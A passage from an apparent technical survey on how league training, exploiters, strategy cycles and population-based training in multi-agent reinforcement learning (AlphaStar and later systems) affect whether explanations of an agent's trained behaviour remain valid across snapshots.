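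An agent's behaviour also depended on its initialisation. Every agent started from the imitation policy, and main exploiters returned to it after every save. If an exploiter has an odd habit, a researcher can run the same fixed-state probe on the imitation policy. If the habit is already there, the league opponents did not create it, although they may have allowed it to persist.

Another was a penalty, applied throughout training, for departing from the imitation policy's action probabilities. In the invented game, suppose an agent maximises its win rate minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far its probabilities have moved from the human ones. If *h*(*a*) is the human probability of plan *a* and *u*(*a*) is the plan's win rate, the best policy chooses *a* with probability proportional to *h*(*a*) × exp(*u*(*a*)/λ).

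Against the earlier mixture, Rush wins 65% of the time, Expand 49% and Defend 46%. If humans rush 20% of the time, expand 60% and defend 20%, and λ is 0.2, the agent will rush 37% of the time, expand 49% and defend 14%. Expand is its most common choice even though Rush wins more often. The training objective rewards this behavior, but a reader who considered only the opponents would mistake it for a failure to learn. AlphaStar's penalty applied to individual actions during a game rather than to a single choice of plan, but it could preserve human habits in the same way.

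The third influence was the strategy statistic *z*, a summary of how a human played one game. It lists the first 20 buildings and units that the player constructed, along with the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during the game. In some training games, the main agents received a *z* from a human game and earned extra reward for following it, while in others they chose their own strategy. A main agent that opens with flying units may be following *z*, so anyone describing its behaviour should say whether it had received one. DeepMind did not give the main agents a *z* when testing them against human players.

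DeepMind says human data was needed because some strategies are easier to improve than others, and ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the easier ones. The agent stops practising the rest, so they look worse and worse. Human data kept those neglected strategies in use long enough for the agent to learn whether they could work.

The researchers tested how much human data mattered in a smaller experiment, which used one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and only main agents. They trained each version for up to 10 billion steps, which takes about two days at the full league's speed. They then rated each version on the Elo scale, where a larger rating gap means a higher expected win rate for the stronger player.

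| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| With the penalty as well | 1,400 |
| With the penalty and *z* | 1,540 |

Agents that started from human play and then trained freely gained only 84 rating points over imitation alone. The penalty added another 380 points. By the formula in the AlphaStar paper, an agent trained with the penalty would win about 72% of games against one trained without it. The agents benefited from staying close to human play throughout training. We can't tell from the ratings which behaviours came from humans, but this benefit makes it risky to attribute a main agent's whole style to its opponents.

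### What the exploiters added

The same small set-up gives some evidence about how the choice of opponents affects strength. Main agents that DeepMind trained against uniformly drawn past snapshots reached an Elo of 1,143, and those trained with PFSP reached 1,273. Plain self-play reached 1,519, and an even mix of self-play and PFSP reached 1,540. PFSP therefore added little to self-play by this measure, though agents trained with plain self-play were more prone to forgetting how to beat old opponents.

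Adding exploiters made a larger difference. The researchers compared three leagues by the strength of their main agents and by relative population performance, which is the expected result when two leagues play each other and each chooses among its members according to a Nash equilibrium. A league scores well if some mixture of its members can beat the other league without being easy to exploit.

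| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The main agents gained 284 points in total, enough to win about 67% of games against main agents from the league without exploiters. Relative population performance rose much more steeply, but it covers the whole league, including the exploiters, so it doesn't measure how much the main agents improved.

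These results support the general claim that exploiters changed what the main agents learnt. They are less useful for explaining a particular habit, because the researchers reported ratings rather than the behaviours that produced them. The experiment also covered only one map and one match-up, and ran for a fraction of the full training time.

### New armies and weaker exploiters

DeepMind also counted the units that the Protoss agents built over the 44 days. The exploiters moved rapidly through different combinations of units, unlike the main agents. The reset rules may explain this. A main exploiter starts again from the human policy after each save, so two consecutive snapshots are separate attempts from the same starting point rather than earlier and later versions of one agent.

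This affects what it means for an explanation to still hold after an update. Suppose one main-exploiter snapshot relies on flying units and the next relies on ground troops. The main agents may have learnt to beat the flying units, or the second attempt may just have found a different weakness. A researcher can distinguish these cases by playing the old exploiter against the newer main agents. League exploiters continue training the same policy after three out of four saves, so the usual comparison of consecutive snapshots often makes sense for them, and it always does for main agents.

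The main exploiters' ratings fell as training went on, which the AlphaStar researchers took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. They also trained a separate set of agents to follow 17 strategies, such as early flying units, and kept these agents out of the league. The main agents beat more and more of these strategies over time, which was further evidence of robustness.

But ratings would also fall if the exploiters' task became too hard for the time available. Each main exploiter had at most four billion steps to get from human-level play to beating an opponent that had been training for weeks. Huang, Wu and colleagues reported in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that the exploiters in their reimplementation of AlphaStar gradually lost the ability to counter the main agent. They suggest that searching the whole space of possible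 strategies for a counter became too difficult.

The two explanations can both be true, since a more robust opponent is harder to exploit. They differ on whether serious weaknesses remained. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that some did: in AlphaStar's published games against humans, Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with gun towers built near the opponent's base. A failed exploiter therefore shows only that one training run did not find a winning strategy. It would be a mistake to explain its snapshot by assuming that the main agent had no weaknesses left.

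### The same rules in a smaller league

A league's rules determine which agents can play each other, but the agents' strategies depend on what they discover. For example, the *TStarBot-X* researchers copied AlphaStar's set-up for the Zerg race, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Their system processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several runs, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league built only a narrow range of units. The researchers suspect that the agents explored too little.

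As in AlphaStar, a main agent from this league was a response to self-play, past snapshots and exploiters, but those opponents exposed it to much less variety. An explanation based only on the agent type and the matchmaking percentages would miss this difference.

To add variety, the researchers trained separate imitation policies on human games with particular units or strategies, then used them as starting points for new exploiters. Such an exploiter's choice of units may reflect the human games its starting policy imitated more than any weakness in the main agent. The researchers also kept training some old exploiters that other agents could still beat, so these snapshots had a longer training history than AlphaStar's main exploiters.

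During the last 15 days of a 57-day run, the researchers also penalised each agent for moving too far from its own snapshot of about 12 hours earlier. They saw faster improvement after adding the penalty. Because the penalty favours similarity, similar behaviour in consecutive snapshots is weaker evidence that the behaviour still works against the opponents.

### Exploiters with assigned strategies

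Huang and colleagues designed the ROA-Star league to address the problem of exploiters failing. AlphaStar's exploiters had no strategy statistic *z* and had to find an attack without one. ROA-Star kept some of these exploiters and added two kinds that train with a fixed *z* until their next reset.

Exploitative exploiters receive a strategy that the main agent already wins with often. They start from the main agent's latest parameters and refine that strategy for the whole run. Explorative exploiters receive a strategy that the main agent has trouble carrying out, which the researchers detect by comparing the buildings and units in *z* with those the main agent constructs. These exploiters start from the human imitation policy and earn reward for each correct item up to their first mistake.

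If an exploitative exploiter opens in the same way as the main agent, this is probably because of its copied parameters and assigned strategy. Its response to the opponent is more likely to be in details such as how it controls its units in battle. For an explorative exploiter, the functional explanation has to include the gap in the main agent's repertoire that led the league to assign that strategy. In both cases, a researcher needs the record of which *z* the exploiter received.

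ROA-Star also changed the reward for scouting (sending units to see what the opponent is doing). A separate network, trained on human games, predicts the opponent's hidden units and buildings. Every 30 seconds, the agent earns a reward if its observations have improved the prediction. Frequent scouting in a ROA-Star snapshot may therefore have earned rewards even in games where it didn't help the agent win. Huang and colleagues report that this reward greatly increased effective scouting and improved overall performance, so the scouting probably did help in many games.

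### Learning from the opponent's own estimates

The exploiters in Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, respond to something that an opponent's visible play does not fully reveal. Each exploiter trains against one frozen main agent, whose network estimates how much reward it can expect from each possible action. The exploiter earns more when the main agent's estimates are low. At each step its reward is

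*r* − αγ × max over *a* of *Q*<sub>main</sub>(*s′*, *a*)

where *r* is the ordinary reward from the game, *s′* is the next state and *Q*<sub>main</sub> is the main agent's estimate. The second term disappears when the game ends. The constant α controls how much the estimates count, and γ is the discount factor.

This gives the exploiter useful feedback before the game ends, but the main agent can be wrong about its own prospects. If it underrates a position that favours it, the exploiter gets a reward for steering the game there. Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee the same optimal policy as the original reward. In Connect 4, they tested an agent that relied entirely on an imperfect opponent's evaluation. It failed to learn and ended with an average score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. A version that gave the evaluation a weight of only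 0.01 learnt faster than an ordinary agent.

The experiments in the fighting game *For Honor* used small leagues with main agents and main exploiters but no human data. An exploiter counted as successful when it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. The new method produced 11 successful exploiters in 24 hours in each of three runs. Over 100 hours, it produced 16, compared with 13 for ordinary exploiters. The best main agent from the new method's league won 80% of 1,000 duels against the best one from the league with ordinary exploiters.

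To explain one of these exploiters, a researcher should save the main agent's value estimates as well as its policy, because two main agents could play identically and still produce different exploiters if they evaluated the same positions differently. But the exploiters in *For Honor* began each generation with random parameters, so the researcher doesn't have to account for human play or an earlier exploiter.

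### A racing league with a fixed pool

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a league with simpler rules, used to train one agent for races with up to four drones. Its opponents came from its own past snapshots with 75% probability, and otherwise from a pool of 20 fixed policies. Four of these had trained alone for speed and could not observe other drones. The other 16 came from different stages of a run in which four agents trained together, each with its own network.

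The league saved a snapshot every 100 training iterations, for about 55 in total. With *K* snapshots, the chance of drawing the *k*th oldest as an opponent is *k*<sup>0.9</sup> divided by the sum of *j*<sup>0.9</sup> for *j* from 1 to *K*. By the end of training, the newest snapshot is about 37 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest, and the newer half makes up almost three quarters of the opponents drawn. Because these probabilities depend only on the snapshots' ages, a researcher can reconstruct the opponent mixture at any point in training without knowing which agents were beating which, as PFSP would require.

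The fixed pool also makes some functional claims easier to test. Geles and colleagues trained another agent only against its own past snapshots, so comparing the two agents shows what the other 20 policies contributed. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races against varied opponents, the agent trained without the pool completed about 80% of the race distance on average. The league-trained agent completed more and had slightly faster laps, at 4.96 seconds instead of 5.06. This suggests that some of its ability to avoid unfamiliar drones came from the pool. However, some test opponents were trained in the same ways as policies in the pool, so part of the advantage may reflect familiarity with such opponents.

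The policies that had trained together show why the mixture matters. They avoided almost all collisions with their training partners by settling on different racing lines, but when each raced against copies of itself, average completion fell to about 60%. They had learnt to fit particular partners, as the Laser Tag agents had in Lanctot and colleagues' earlier experiment.

But a drone that keeps its distance may not be responding only to its opponents. The reward included a penalty for flying too close to another drone, and increasing that penalty made racing safer but slower. The agent also spent the first part of its training with opponents it could neither see nor hit, so it may have learned its basic racing line before it had anyone to avoid.

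## Do strategies cycle or settle, and what does either do to an explanation?

AlphaStar's league mixed old opponents and exploiters into training partly to stop its agents from cycling through the same strategies. A strategy cycle is a set of strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. The three plans in the invented game form one. If training keeps going round such a cycle, an explanation of a snapshot can become false and later true again. If training settles, the explanation is more likely to stay true.

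### An explanation that comes and goes

Suppose an agent trains by plain self-play and finds an exact best response to its predecessor at every stage. Someone explains the third snapshot by saying, "It defends because its opponents rush." The table shows whether this claim holds for each of six snapshots.

| Snapshot | Opponent in training | Plan it learns | Win rate against that opponent | Is the claim true of it? |
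|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Expand | – | No |
| 2 | Expand | Rush | 80% | No |
| 3 | Rush | Defend | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Defend | Expand | 60% | No |
| 5 | Expand | Rush | 80% | No |
| 6 | Rush | Defend | 80% | Yes |

A researcher who kept only every third snapshot would compare snapshot 3 with snapshot 6 and conclude that the explanation still held, while one who kept them all would see it fail at the update after snapshot 3. Both would be right about the snapshots they compared, so anyone claiming that an explanation still holds has to state the interval between snapshots.

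Win rates against the previous snapshot would not reveal the cycling, because each snapshot beats the one before it, just as it would if the policy were steadily improving. Snapshot 6 would win only half its games against snapshot 3.

The word "because" can also express two different claims. The first is that snapshot 3 learnt to defend when its opponent was rushing, which stays true whatever happens later. The second is that defending is the best response to the current opponents, which switches between true and false as those opponents change.

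### A steady average of changing snapshots

In fictitious play, each player responds to the whole history of opponent policies instead of only the latest one. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* cites the classic result that, in two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of past policies converges to a Nash equilibrium. This result applies to the mixture, and individual snapshots can behave very differently.

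Suppose the agent again starts with Expand, then always learns the exact best response to a uniform draw from its past snapshots. If two plans tie, it keeps its current one.

| Snapshots in the pool | Rush | Expand | Defend | Next snapshot | Its win rate against the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 70% | Defend | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15% | 45% | 40% | Rush | 51.5% |
| 1,000 | 14.0% | 39.4% | 46.6% | Expand | 50.5% |

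The equilibrium is about 14.3% Rush, 42.9% Expand and 42.9% Defend. The pool's shares swing around these values as they approach them, so they are slightly further from equilibrium at 1,000 snapshots than at 100. But the best reply to the pool gains less and less, as the last column shows.

No snapshot plays the equilibrium mixture, since each one commits to a single plan. The agent still cycles through the plans, but more slowly as the pool grows. Its first run of Defend covers 12 snapshots, from the 4th to the 15th, whereas a later run covers 105, from the 877th to the 981st. Someone comparing the 900th snapshot with the 950th would find no change in behaviour and might think training had settled.

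The advantage of defending also shrinks. When the agent first learns to defend, two thirds of the pool rushes and Defend wins 67% of its games. With 900 snapshots in the pool, only 15.6% of them rush, and Defend wins 50.5%. "It defends because its opponents rush" loosely fits both cases, but in the second it means that opponents rush slightly more often than they would at equilibrium. A functional claim that included the share of opponents playing each strategy and the resulting win rate would distinguish the two cases.

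### Separating skill from cycles

Opponents matter less in some games than in others. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Write φ(*v*, *w*) for the advantage of agent *v* over agent *w*, such as its win rate minus 50%. In a purely transitive game, every agent has a rating *f*, and

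φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)

In a purely cyclic game, each agent's advantages over its opponents average to zero, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others.

Splitting the invented game starts with a rating for each plan, equal to its average advantage over all three plans, counting zero against itself. Rush gets 0, Expand −6.7 percentage points and Defend +6.7. For each pair of plans, subtracting the difference between their ratings from the actual advantage of one over the other leaves the cyclic part.

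| Pairing | Actual advantage | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush against Expand | +30 | +6.7 | +23.3 |
| Expand against Defend | +10 | −13.3 | +23.3 |
| Defend against Rush | +30 | +6.7 | +23.3 |

The cyclic part is an even game of rock-paper-scissors. The ratings alone predict that Defend beats Expand 63% of the time, but it actually wins 40%.

In a transitive game, the same policy is best against every opponent, so we can explain why a behaviour won without identifying the opponents. The opponents can still affect how fast the agent learns, since it learns little from those that are much too weak.

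The split depends on how common each agent is in the population. If we weight the three plans by their equilibrium shares of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, all the ratings become zero and the whole game counts as cyclic. A rating that seems to describe an agent's skill may therefore change when the league adds more copies of another agent.

The size of the cyclic part also depends on how researchers measure advantage. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) lists win probability minus a half and the log odds of winning among the options. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 94% of the time. These results fit a standard Elo ranking, and on the log-odds scale the advantages add up almost exactly. Measured as win probability minus a half, the advantages are 30, 30 and 44 percentage points. Since 30 and 30 don't add up to 44, splitting the advantages into transitive and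 cyclic parts gives a nonzero cyclic part, even though the three agents don't form a cycle. A nonzero cyclic part is therefore not enough to show that training could cycle.

An explanation can also be misleading because the league lacks some agents. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that researchers have only partly observed. In a league with only Rush and Defend, for example, Rush would look useless, but it would be the best reply to an Expand player if one joined. The explanation "the agent stopped rushing because rushing is weak" would fit the original league's results but describe the game poorly.

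### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game to show what a purely cyclic game looks like when agents can change gradually. Each agent is a point on a disc, and the advantage of *v* over *w* is

φ(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁

An agent beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The best response to an opponent is the point on the edge a quarter turn clockwise from it. Repeated best responses therefore circle the disc and return to the start after four steps. The centre ties with every agent, so it is an equilibrium.

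To improve against *w*, agent *v* should move in the direction (*w*₂, −*w*₁), which depends only on the opponent. In a transitive game, the best direction depends on the agent's own position and is the same for every opponent. Most games have both cyclic and transitive parts, so each training step may reflect partly a general gain in skill and partly the particular opponent.

The choice of opponents also determines whether a population of agents becomes more varied. If agents that beat each other in a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, each train against the one that beats them, they become more alike. Rock trained against paper, for example, becomes more like scissors. If each trains against the agent it already beats, they become more different and better at exploiting predictable opponents.

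Balduzzi and colleagues built a training method on the second idea. Each agent with weight in the population's equilibrium trains against the members it beats or ties with. In two resource-allocation games, the resulting populations outperformed those from self-play and from responding to the uniform mixture. A snapshot from this method was trained against opponents it could already beat or tie with, whereas PFSP's default weighting mostly gives an agent opponents it loses to. The same behaviour could therefore need opposite functional explanations under the two methods.

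### Where cycles are most common

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles at that level. The top is widest in the middle. It narrows at both ends because few strategies are very strong and losing to everyone also takes some skill.

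Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long cycles exist in many games. Suppose each player can use harmless moves to signal a number to the other while either can still win. Strategies can then be designed to signal their own number, read the opponent's, look up in a table which of them should win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. If players can send *n* bits this way, a cycle of about 2<sup>*n*</sup> strategies exists. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies, and that Go allows at least 1,000 bits.

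These strategies are weak because they are designed to lose whenever the table requires it, and according to the paper, people are unlikely to play them. The proof shows that cycles exist, but not that ordinary training would run into them.

The researchers therefore also tested samples of strategies. For each game, they created about 1,000 agents from search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. They computed a Nash equilibrium, grouped the agents it used, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. In games such as Connect Four and small versions of Go, the groups were largest at middling strength. In Blotto, where players divide their forces between several battlefields, the groups kept growing as skill increased.

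They then simulated learning with a population of fixed size. At each step, they replaced the oldest member with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all the real games, but above some critical size, almost all runs reached the strongest strategies. No size was enough in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in a purely transitive game.

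Human games also fit the hypothesis. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the spinning-top shape in games from two online platforms, with the most cycles among players rated between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

If the hypothesis holds for a given game, explanations of snapshots from the middle of training should depend more on the opponents at that point than explanations of very strong snapshots do. This is an inference from patterns of wins and losses, as none of these studies tracked an explanation across snapshots. Cycles also don't always disappear among the strongest strategies. On a 3×3 Go board, the strongest group still contained several.

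### Populations that return to earlier states

The agents in the invented game have so far jumped from one plan to another, but a population of learners may shift gradually. In the replicator dynamic, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, a strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to how much better or worse it does than the average. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) studies this model in symmetric two-player zero-sum games. It represents a game as a combination of disc games, and in those coordinates the population moves like a set of coupled oscillators.

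The population's long-run behaviour depends on whether any equilibrium uses every strategy. If one does, the population keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started, which is called recurrence. If none does, at least one strategy is dominated and dies out, and the population then cycles among the remaining strategies. It settles only when one pure strategy dominates all the others.

The invented game has an equilibrium that uses all three plans, so its population circles. Write *r*, *e* and *d* for the shares of Rush, Expand and Defend. Working through the replicator equations shows that

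*r* × *e*³ × *d*³

never changes. A population with 10% Rush, 70% Expand and 20% Defend has the same value as one with 10% Rush, 20% Expand and 70% Defend, so it will pass from one to the other and back again. Rush is the best response to the first population and Expand to the second. Along the way, the share of rushers varies between about 2% and 41%, while its average over time is the equilibrium share of 1/7.

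Lechon-Alonso and colleagues conclude from this kind of behaviour that a long stretch of history may be rational on average, but the population at one moment can be justified only by the process that produced it. If they are right, facts about the game alone would not explain why a population currently contains 41% rushers, and the explanation would have to mention the earlier populations.

It is unclear how far this applies to trained agents. The recurrence result assumes continuous change and leaves out the errors and limits of neural networks. When researchers simulate the replicator dynamic in discrete steps, the population moves away from the equilibrium instead of circling it at a constant distance. A league also draws opponents from its past, unlike the basic model. Finding out whether a particular league cycles therefore requires measurement.

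### Did AlphaStar's league cycle?

For its 2019 results, DeepMind played the league's snapshots against each other and counted cycles of three in which each snapshot beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter, and only around 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Later main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters.

Part of this gap arises because far more of the possible triples include an exploiter. At about two snapshots a day from each of three main agents, roughly 280 of the nearly 900 snapshots would have been main agents. That gives about 3.6 million triples of main agents and 117 million triples with at least one exploiter. On this estimate, 0.006% of the main-agent triples and 2.6% of the triples with an exploiter were cycles. Cycles were therefore still several hundred times as common when exploiters were involved, though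 the raw counts differ by a factor of 15,000.

The cycle in the invented game would not have met the 70% threshold, because Expand beats Defend in only 60% of games. The main agents may have had many cycles too weak to count, and even a weak cycle can change which strategy is the best response.

DeepMind's researchers also computed a Nash equilibrium over all the players that existed at each point in training. It put most of its weight on recent players. If the league had cycled as in the invented game, older players would have kept their value. After six snapshots of that game, for example, an equilibrium that weighted identical snapshots equally would give half its weight to the first three. The AlphaStar paper takes the weight on recent players as a sign that the league did not cycle or regress.

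One snapshot, called player 40, entered the equilibrium when the league saved it on day 20. Five days later, newer agents completely dominated it and it had no weight in the equilibrium. We can't infer from this how long an explanation of player 40 would have stayed true. If the invented game gained a new version of Defend that won one percentage point more against every plan and beat the old version 51% of the time, the old version would drop out of the equilibrium at once, but almost everything we might say about why it defends could still be true of the new one. Player 40's successors could equally have beaten it with a completely different strategy.

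DeepMind detected the forgetting under plain self-play by taking each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging this over training. The lowest win rate reveals a single old opponent that the agent can no longer beat, which an average across opponents could hide. In the invented game, an agent that has completed the cycle loses at least 60% of its games to one of its past versions, whichever plan it now plays.

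The main agents' progress against the 17 held-out strategies is harder to interpret. Each pairing consisted of 160 games, but DeepMind chose the strategies by hand. The strategies included a cannon rush, which Grandmaster players also used to beat AlphaStar. An agent that does well against one agent's version of a strategy may still do badly against a stronger player's version.

The games against humans are also inconclusive. Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, and the AlphaStar paper acknowledges that this set-up did not directly measure how easily people could exploit the agent under repeated play.

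Together, the measurements are good evidence that the main agents' results didn't cycle strongly and that the exploiters' results often did. The exploiters' cycling fits their frequent resets and their job of finding specialised attacks. The measurements also suggest, though only indirectly, that explanations of main agents were more likely to remain valid than explanations of exploiters.

### What results leave out

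All of these measures use the outcomes of games. Balduzzi and colleagues explicitly define two agents as behaviourally identical if they get the same results against every opponent, even if their moves differ. They suggest that researchers could also record other data, for example which units each agent builds.

In AlphaStar's league, the mix of units changed throughout training while the payoff matrix showed steady improvement. Someone who saw only the matrix might have assumed that later agents used the same armies as earlier ones, but more skillfully.

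Measures that compare whole populations leave out even more. In the disc game, for example, two populations might each have three agents evenly spaced around a circle, with one circle much larger than the other. Both populations contain the same equilibrium, and their relative population performance is zero, but the agents on the larger circle are much better at exploiting a predictable opponent.

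None of these measures covers a network's internals either. Two snapshots could get the same results through different computations, or use the same computation in strategies that get different results. Researchers can use payoff matrices to decide where to look for a change, but not to identify what changed in the policy or its network.

### Would an equilibrium make explanations last?

An explanation should last if every agent reaches an equilibrium and stays there, because the opponent mixture stops changing. Repeating the payoff calculation later gives the same result, and so should repeating a probe of any situation that comes up in normal play. The policy's internals are also less likely to change once it is no longer adjusting to new opponents.

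But the explanation may have to change when training settles. At the equilibrium of the invented game, all three plans win exactly half their games, so it is false to say that the agent defends because defending wins most often. The agent's choice of plan doesn't affect its win rate against these opponents, but it would if they could respond. If the agent moved one seventh of its games from Defend to Expand, Rush would win 58.6% of games against it.

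A better explanation is that the agent defends in three games out of seven because opponents could profitably rush if it defended less. This describes what opponents could do, whereas the explanation of snapshot 3 described what they were doing. To test the better explanation, the researcher has to change the agent's mixture and calculate or train a best response to the result, rather than count the opponents' plans.

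A game can also have several equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues note that finding an equilibrium becomes trivial if players can always force a tie. If we add a fourth plan to the invented game, called Truce, that wins 50% of the time against everything, then an agent that always plays Truce is at an equilibrium. An agent that never plays Truce and mixes the other three plans as before is also at an equilibrium, as is any blend of the two. All of these agents win half their games against each other, but an explanation of one may be useless for another. Two training runs that both converged may therefore have converged to different behaviour, and a long run may drift between several equilibria instead of staying at one.

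Some situations never arise in equilibrium play, and the equilibrium may put few limits on what the policy would do in them. Czarnecki and colleagues describe this problem in Kuhn poker, a simple card game in which players can bet or pass. If the second player never bets after the first player passes, the first player never uses its planned reply to such a bet, so policies that differ only in that reply play identically against this opponent. The equilibrium rules out only replies bad enough to give the second player a reason to start betting. Further training could change the reply within those limits without affecting any win rate, so an explanation of the reply may become wrong even though play has settled.

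Finally, strategies may settle into a mixture that no single snapshot represents. After 100 rounds of fictitious play in the invented game, the pool contains 15 Rush snapshots, 45 Expand snapshots and 40 Defend snapshots. Drawing one of them at random before each game gives a policy close to equilibrium. To explain that policy, a researcher would have to explain all three kinds of snapshot and why they appear in these proportions. Explaining the latest snapshot alone would cover only one plan. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues similarly point out that an average over time, which anyone with a full record can calculate afterwards, does not describe the population at any particular moment.

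### Methods that aim to settle the latest policy

A single network can represent a mixture by giving each plan a probability. Exact best responses don't produce such a mixture, because they usually switch completely to whichever plan is slightly ahead. Regularised methods make the switch less extreme by rewarding randomness or penalising distance from a reference policy.

In the invented game, suppose the agent maximises its win rate plus τ times the entropy of its policy (a measure of how random its choices are). If *u*(*a*) is the win rate of plan *a*, the best policy chooses *a* with probability proportional to exp(*u*(*a*)/τ). A small change in the opponents now causes only a small change in the best policy. Under self-play, if the agent moves a small enough part of the way towards the best policy at each update, it spirals into a resting point instead of cycling.

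| Weight on randomness, τ | Rush | Expand | Defend | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 31% | 48% | 53.2% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 41% | 44% | 50.2% |
| Exact equilibrium | 14% | 43% | 43% | 50.0% |

When the bonus has a small weight τ, the latest policy comes close to equilibrium without averaging over old snapshots. It settles further away as τ grows. The bonus then causes part of the behaviour, as in Patwa's Big 2 experiments, so a functional explanation has to include the value of τ as well as the opponents.

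DeepNash (Perolat and colleagues, 2022) belongs to this family of methods. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Rudolph and colleagues that standard policy-gradient methods can also do well in cyclic games with hidden information. With a well-tuned schedule for the entropy bonus, which encourages randomness, these methods could match or outperform specialised game-theoretic algorithms.

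McDonald and colleagues tried several methods on Footsies, a simple fighting game in which a single special attack wins the round. Players have to judge distance and timing, and each type of move has a counter. The researchers trained four kinds of agent, with five random seeds each:

- one with a fixed entropy bonus
- one whose bonus started large and shrank during training
- one trained with EMAgnet, which keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own past parameters
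- one that drew past opponents with PFSP

They then froze each final snapshot and trained three new agents to beat it. An equilibrium policy would at least break even on average against any opponent. These snapshots won few games against the new agents. EMAgnet's snapshots lost most often, although they had done better than both kinds of entropy-bonus agent in direct games. PFSP's snapshots had a positive score against all the other methods, but their exploitability did not differ significantly from that of the entropy-bonus agents.

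The researchers had tuned the methods only lightly and made no firm claim about which was best. A stronger opponent might also have found weaknesses that the new agents missed. Even so, the results show why it is risky to assume that a final snapshot is near equilibrium just because its training method aims for one. An explanation that relies on the opponents having settled needs a test like this first.

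In Footsies, the policies also reacted more to their opponents as they improved, and they became less likely to start a fight with one that stood still, which strong opponents rarely do. An early explanation of how an agent approaches a passive opponent could therefore fail later in training, even as the agent got better at the game. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the new behaviour may be harder to exploit, but a game designer might not want it.

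Another behaviour, a special attack, disappeared altogether. It requires the agent to hold the attack button for 15 consecutive decisions and then release it while moving forwards or backwards, a sequence that random play produces about 0.001% of the time. Agents with a fixed entropy bonus learnt the attack briefly and then stopped using it, while agents trained with the other methods almost never used it. McDonald and colleagues think that regularisation may drive out such strategies, since a bonus for random choices makes a long, exact sequence harder to carry out. They consider it still an open question how to keep a valuable strategy of this kind during training.

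## What does population-based training change besides the opponents?

In most of the training methods described so far, each snapshot of an agent is trained from the previous one, though AlphaStar's exploiters regularly returned to parameters trained on human data. PBT routinely replaces a weak agent's parameters with those of a stronger agent. At the same time, it changes the weak agent's training settings and, in some systems, its rewards. Two snapshots with the same label can therefore behave differently even if they faced the same opponents.

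### Train, compare, copy and vary

In PBT, every agent runs the same loop in parallel with the others. As Jaderberg and colleagues set it out in 2017, each agent does the following:

1. It trains for a while with its current settings, such as its learning rate.
2. It measures its performance.
3. Once it has trained long enough since its last change, it compares itself with the rest of the population.
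4. If it is doing badly, it replaces its parameters and settings with those of a stronger agent.
5. It varies the copied settings and goes back to training.

The agents don't wait for each other. The details of steps 3 to 5 depend on the application. In the 2017 reinforcement-learning experiments, agents could copy once every 1 to 10 million steps. Under one rule, an agent in the bottom 20% of the population copied a random agent from the top 20%, and could then multiply each setting by 0.8 or 1.2. Under another rule, an agent picked another agent at random and copied it only if a statistical test on their last ten episodes showed that the other agent did better.

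The settings can affect behaviour directly. In Patwa's Big 2 experiments, agents mixed their actions more when training rewarded randomness. PBT often tunes the weight on that reward, so a snapshot may become more predictable because it inherited a smaller weight. Settings can also change irregularly during training. In a machine-translation run from the 2017 paper, one setting rose almost tenfold, fell back to its initial value and then slowly climbed again. Someone who knows only a setting's final value could easily misjudge the conditions under which the snapshot learnt.

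### Agent 7 before and after a copy

Suppose that in the invented game agent 7 rushes and agent 12 defends. Agent 7 does badly and copies agent 12, so its next snapshot defends. A researcher who compares the two snapshots labelled "agent 7" might look among agent 7's opponents for the reason it changed, but agent 12 learnt to defend by playing its own opponents, and agent 7 only copied it. The new snapshot's real predecessor is agent 12 just before the copy.

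Internal explanations are even easier to get wrong. If agents 7 and 12 started from different random parameters, unit 41 in one network has no particular relation to unit 41 in the other. A claim about unit 41 in the old agent 7 will therefore probably fail on the new one, even though no computation has moved between units. A claim about unit 41 in agent 12 will hold for the new agent 7 at first, because the new agent 7 starts as a copy of agent 12. This does not independently support the claim, since the researcher has tested the same network twice.

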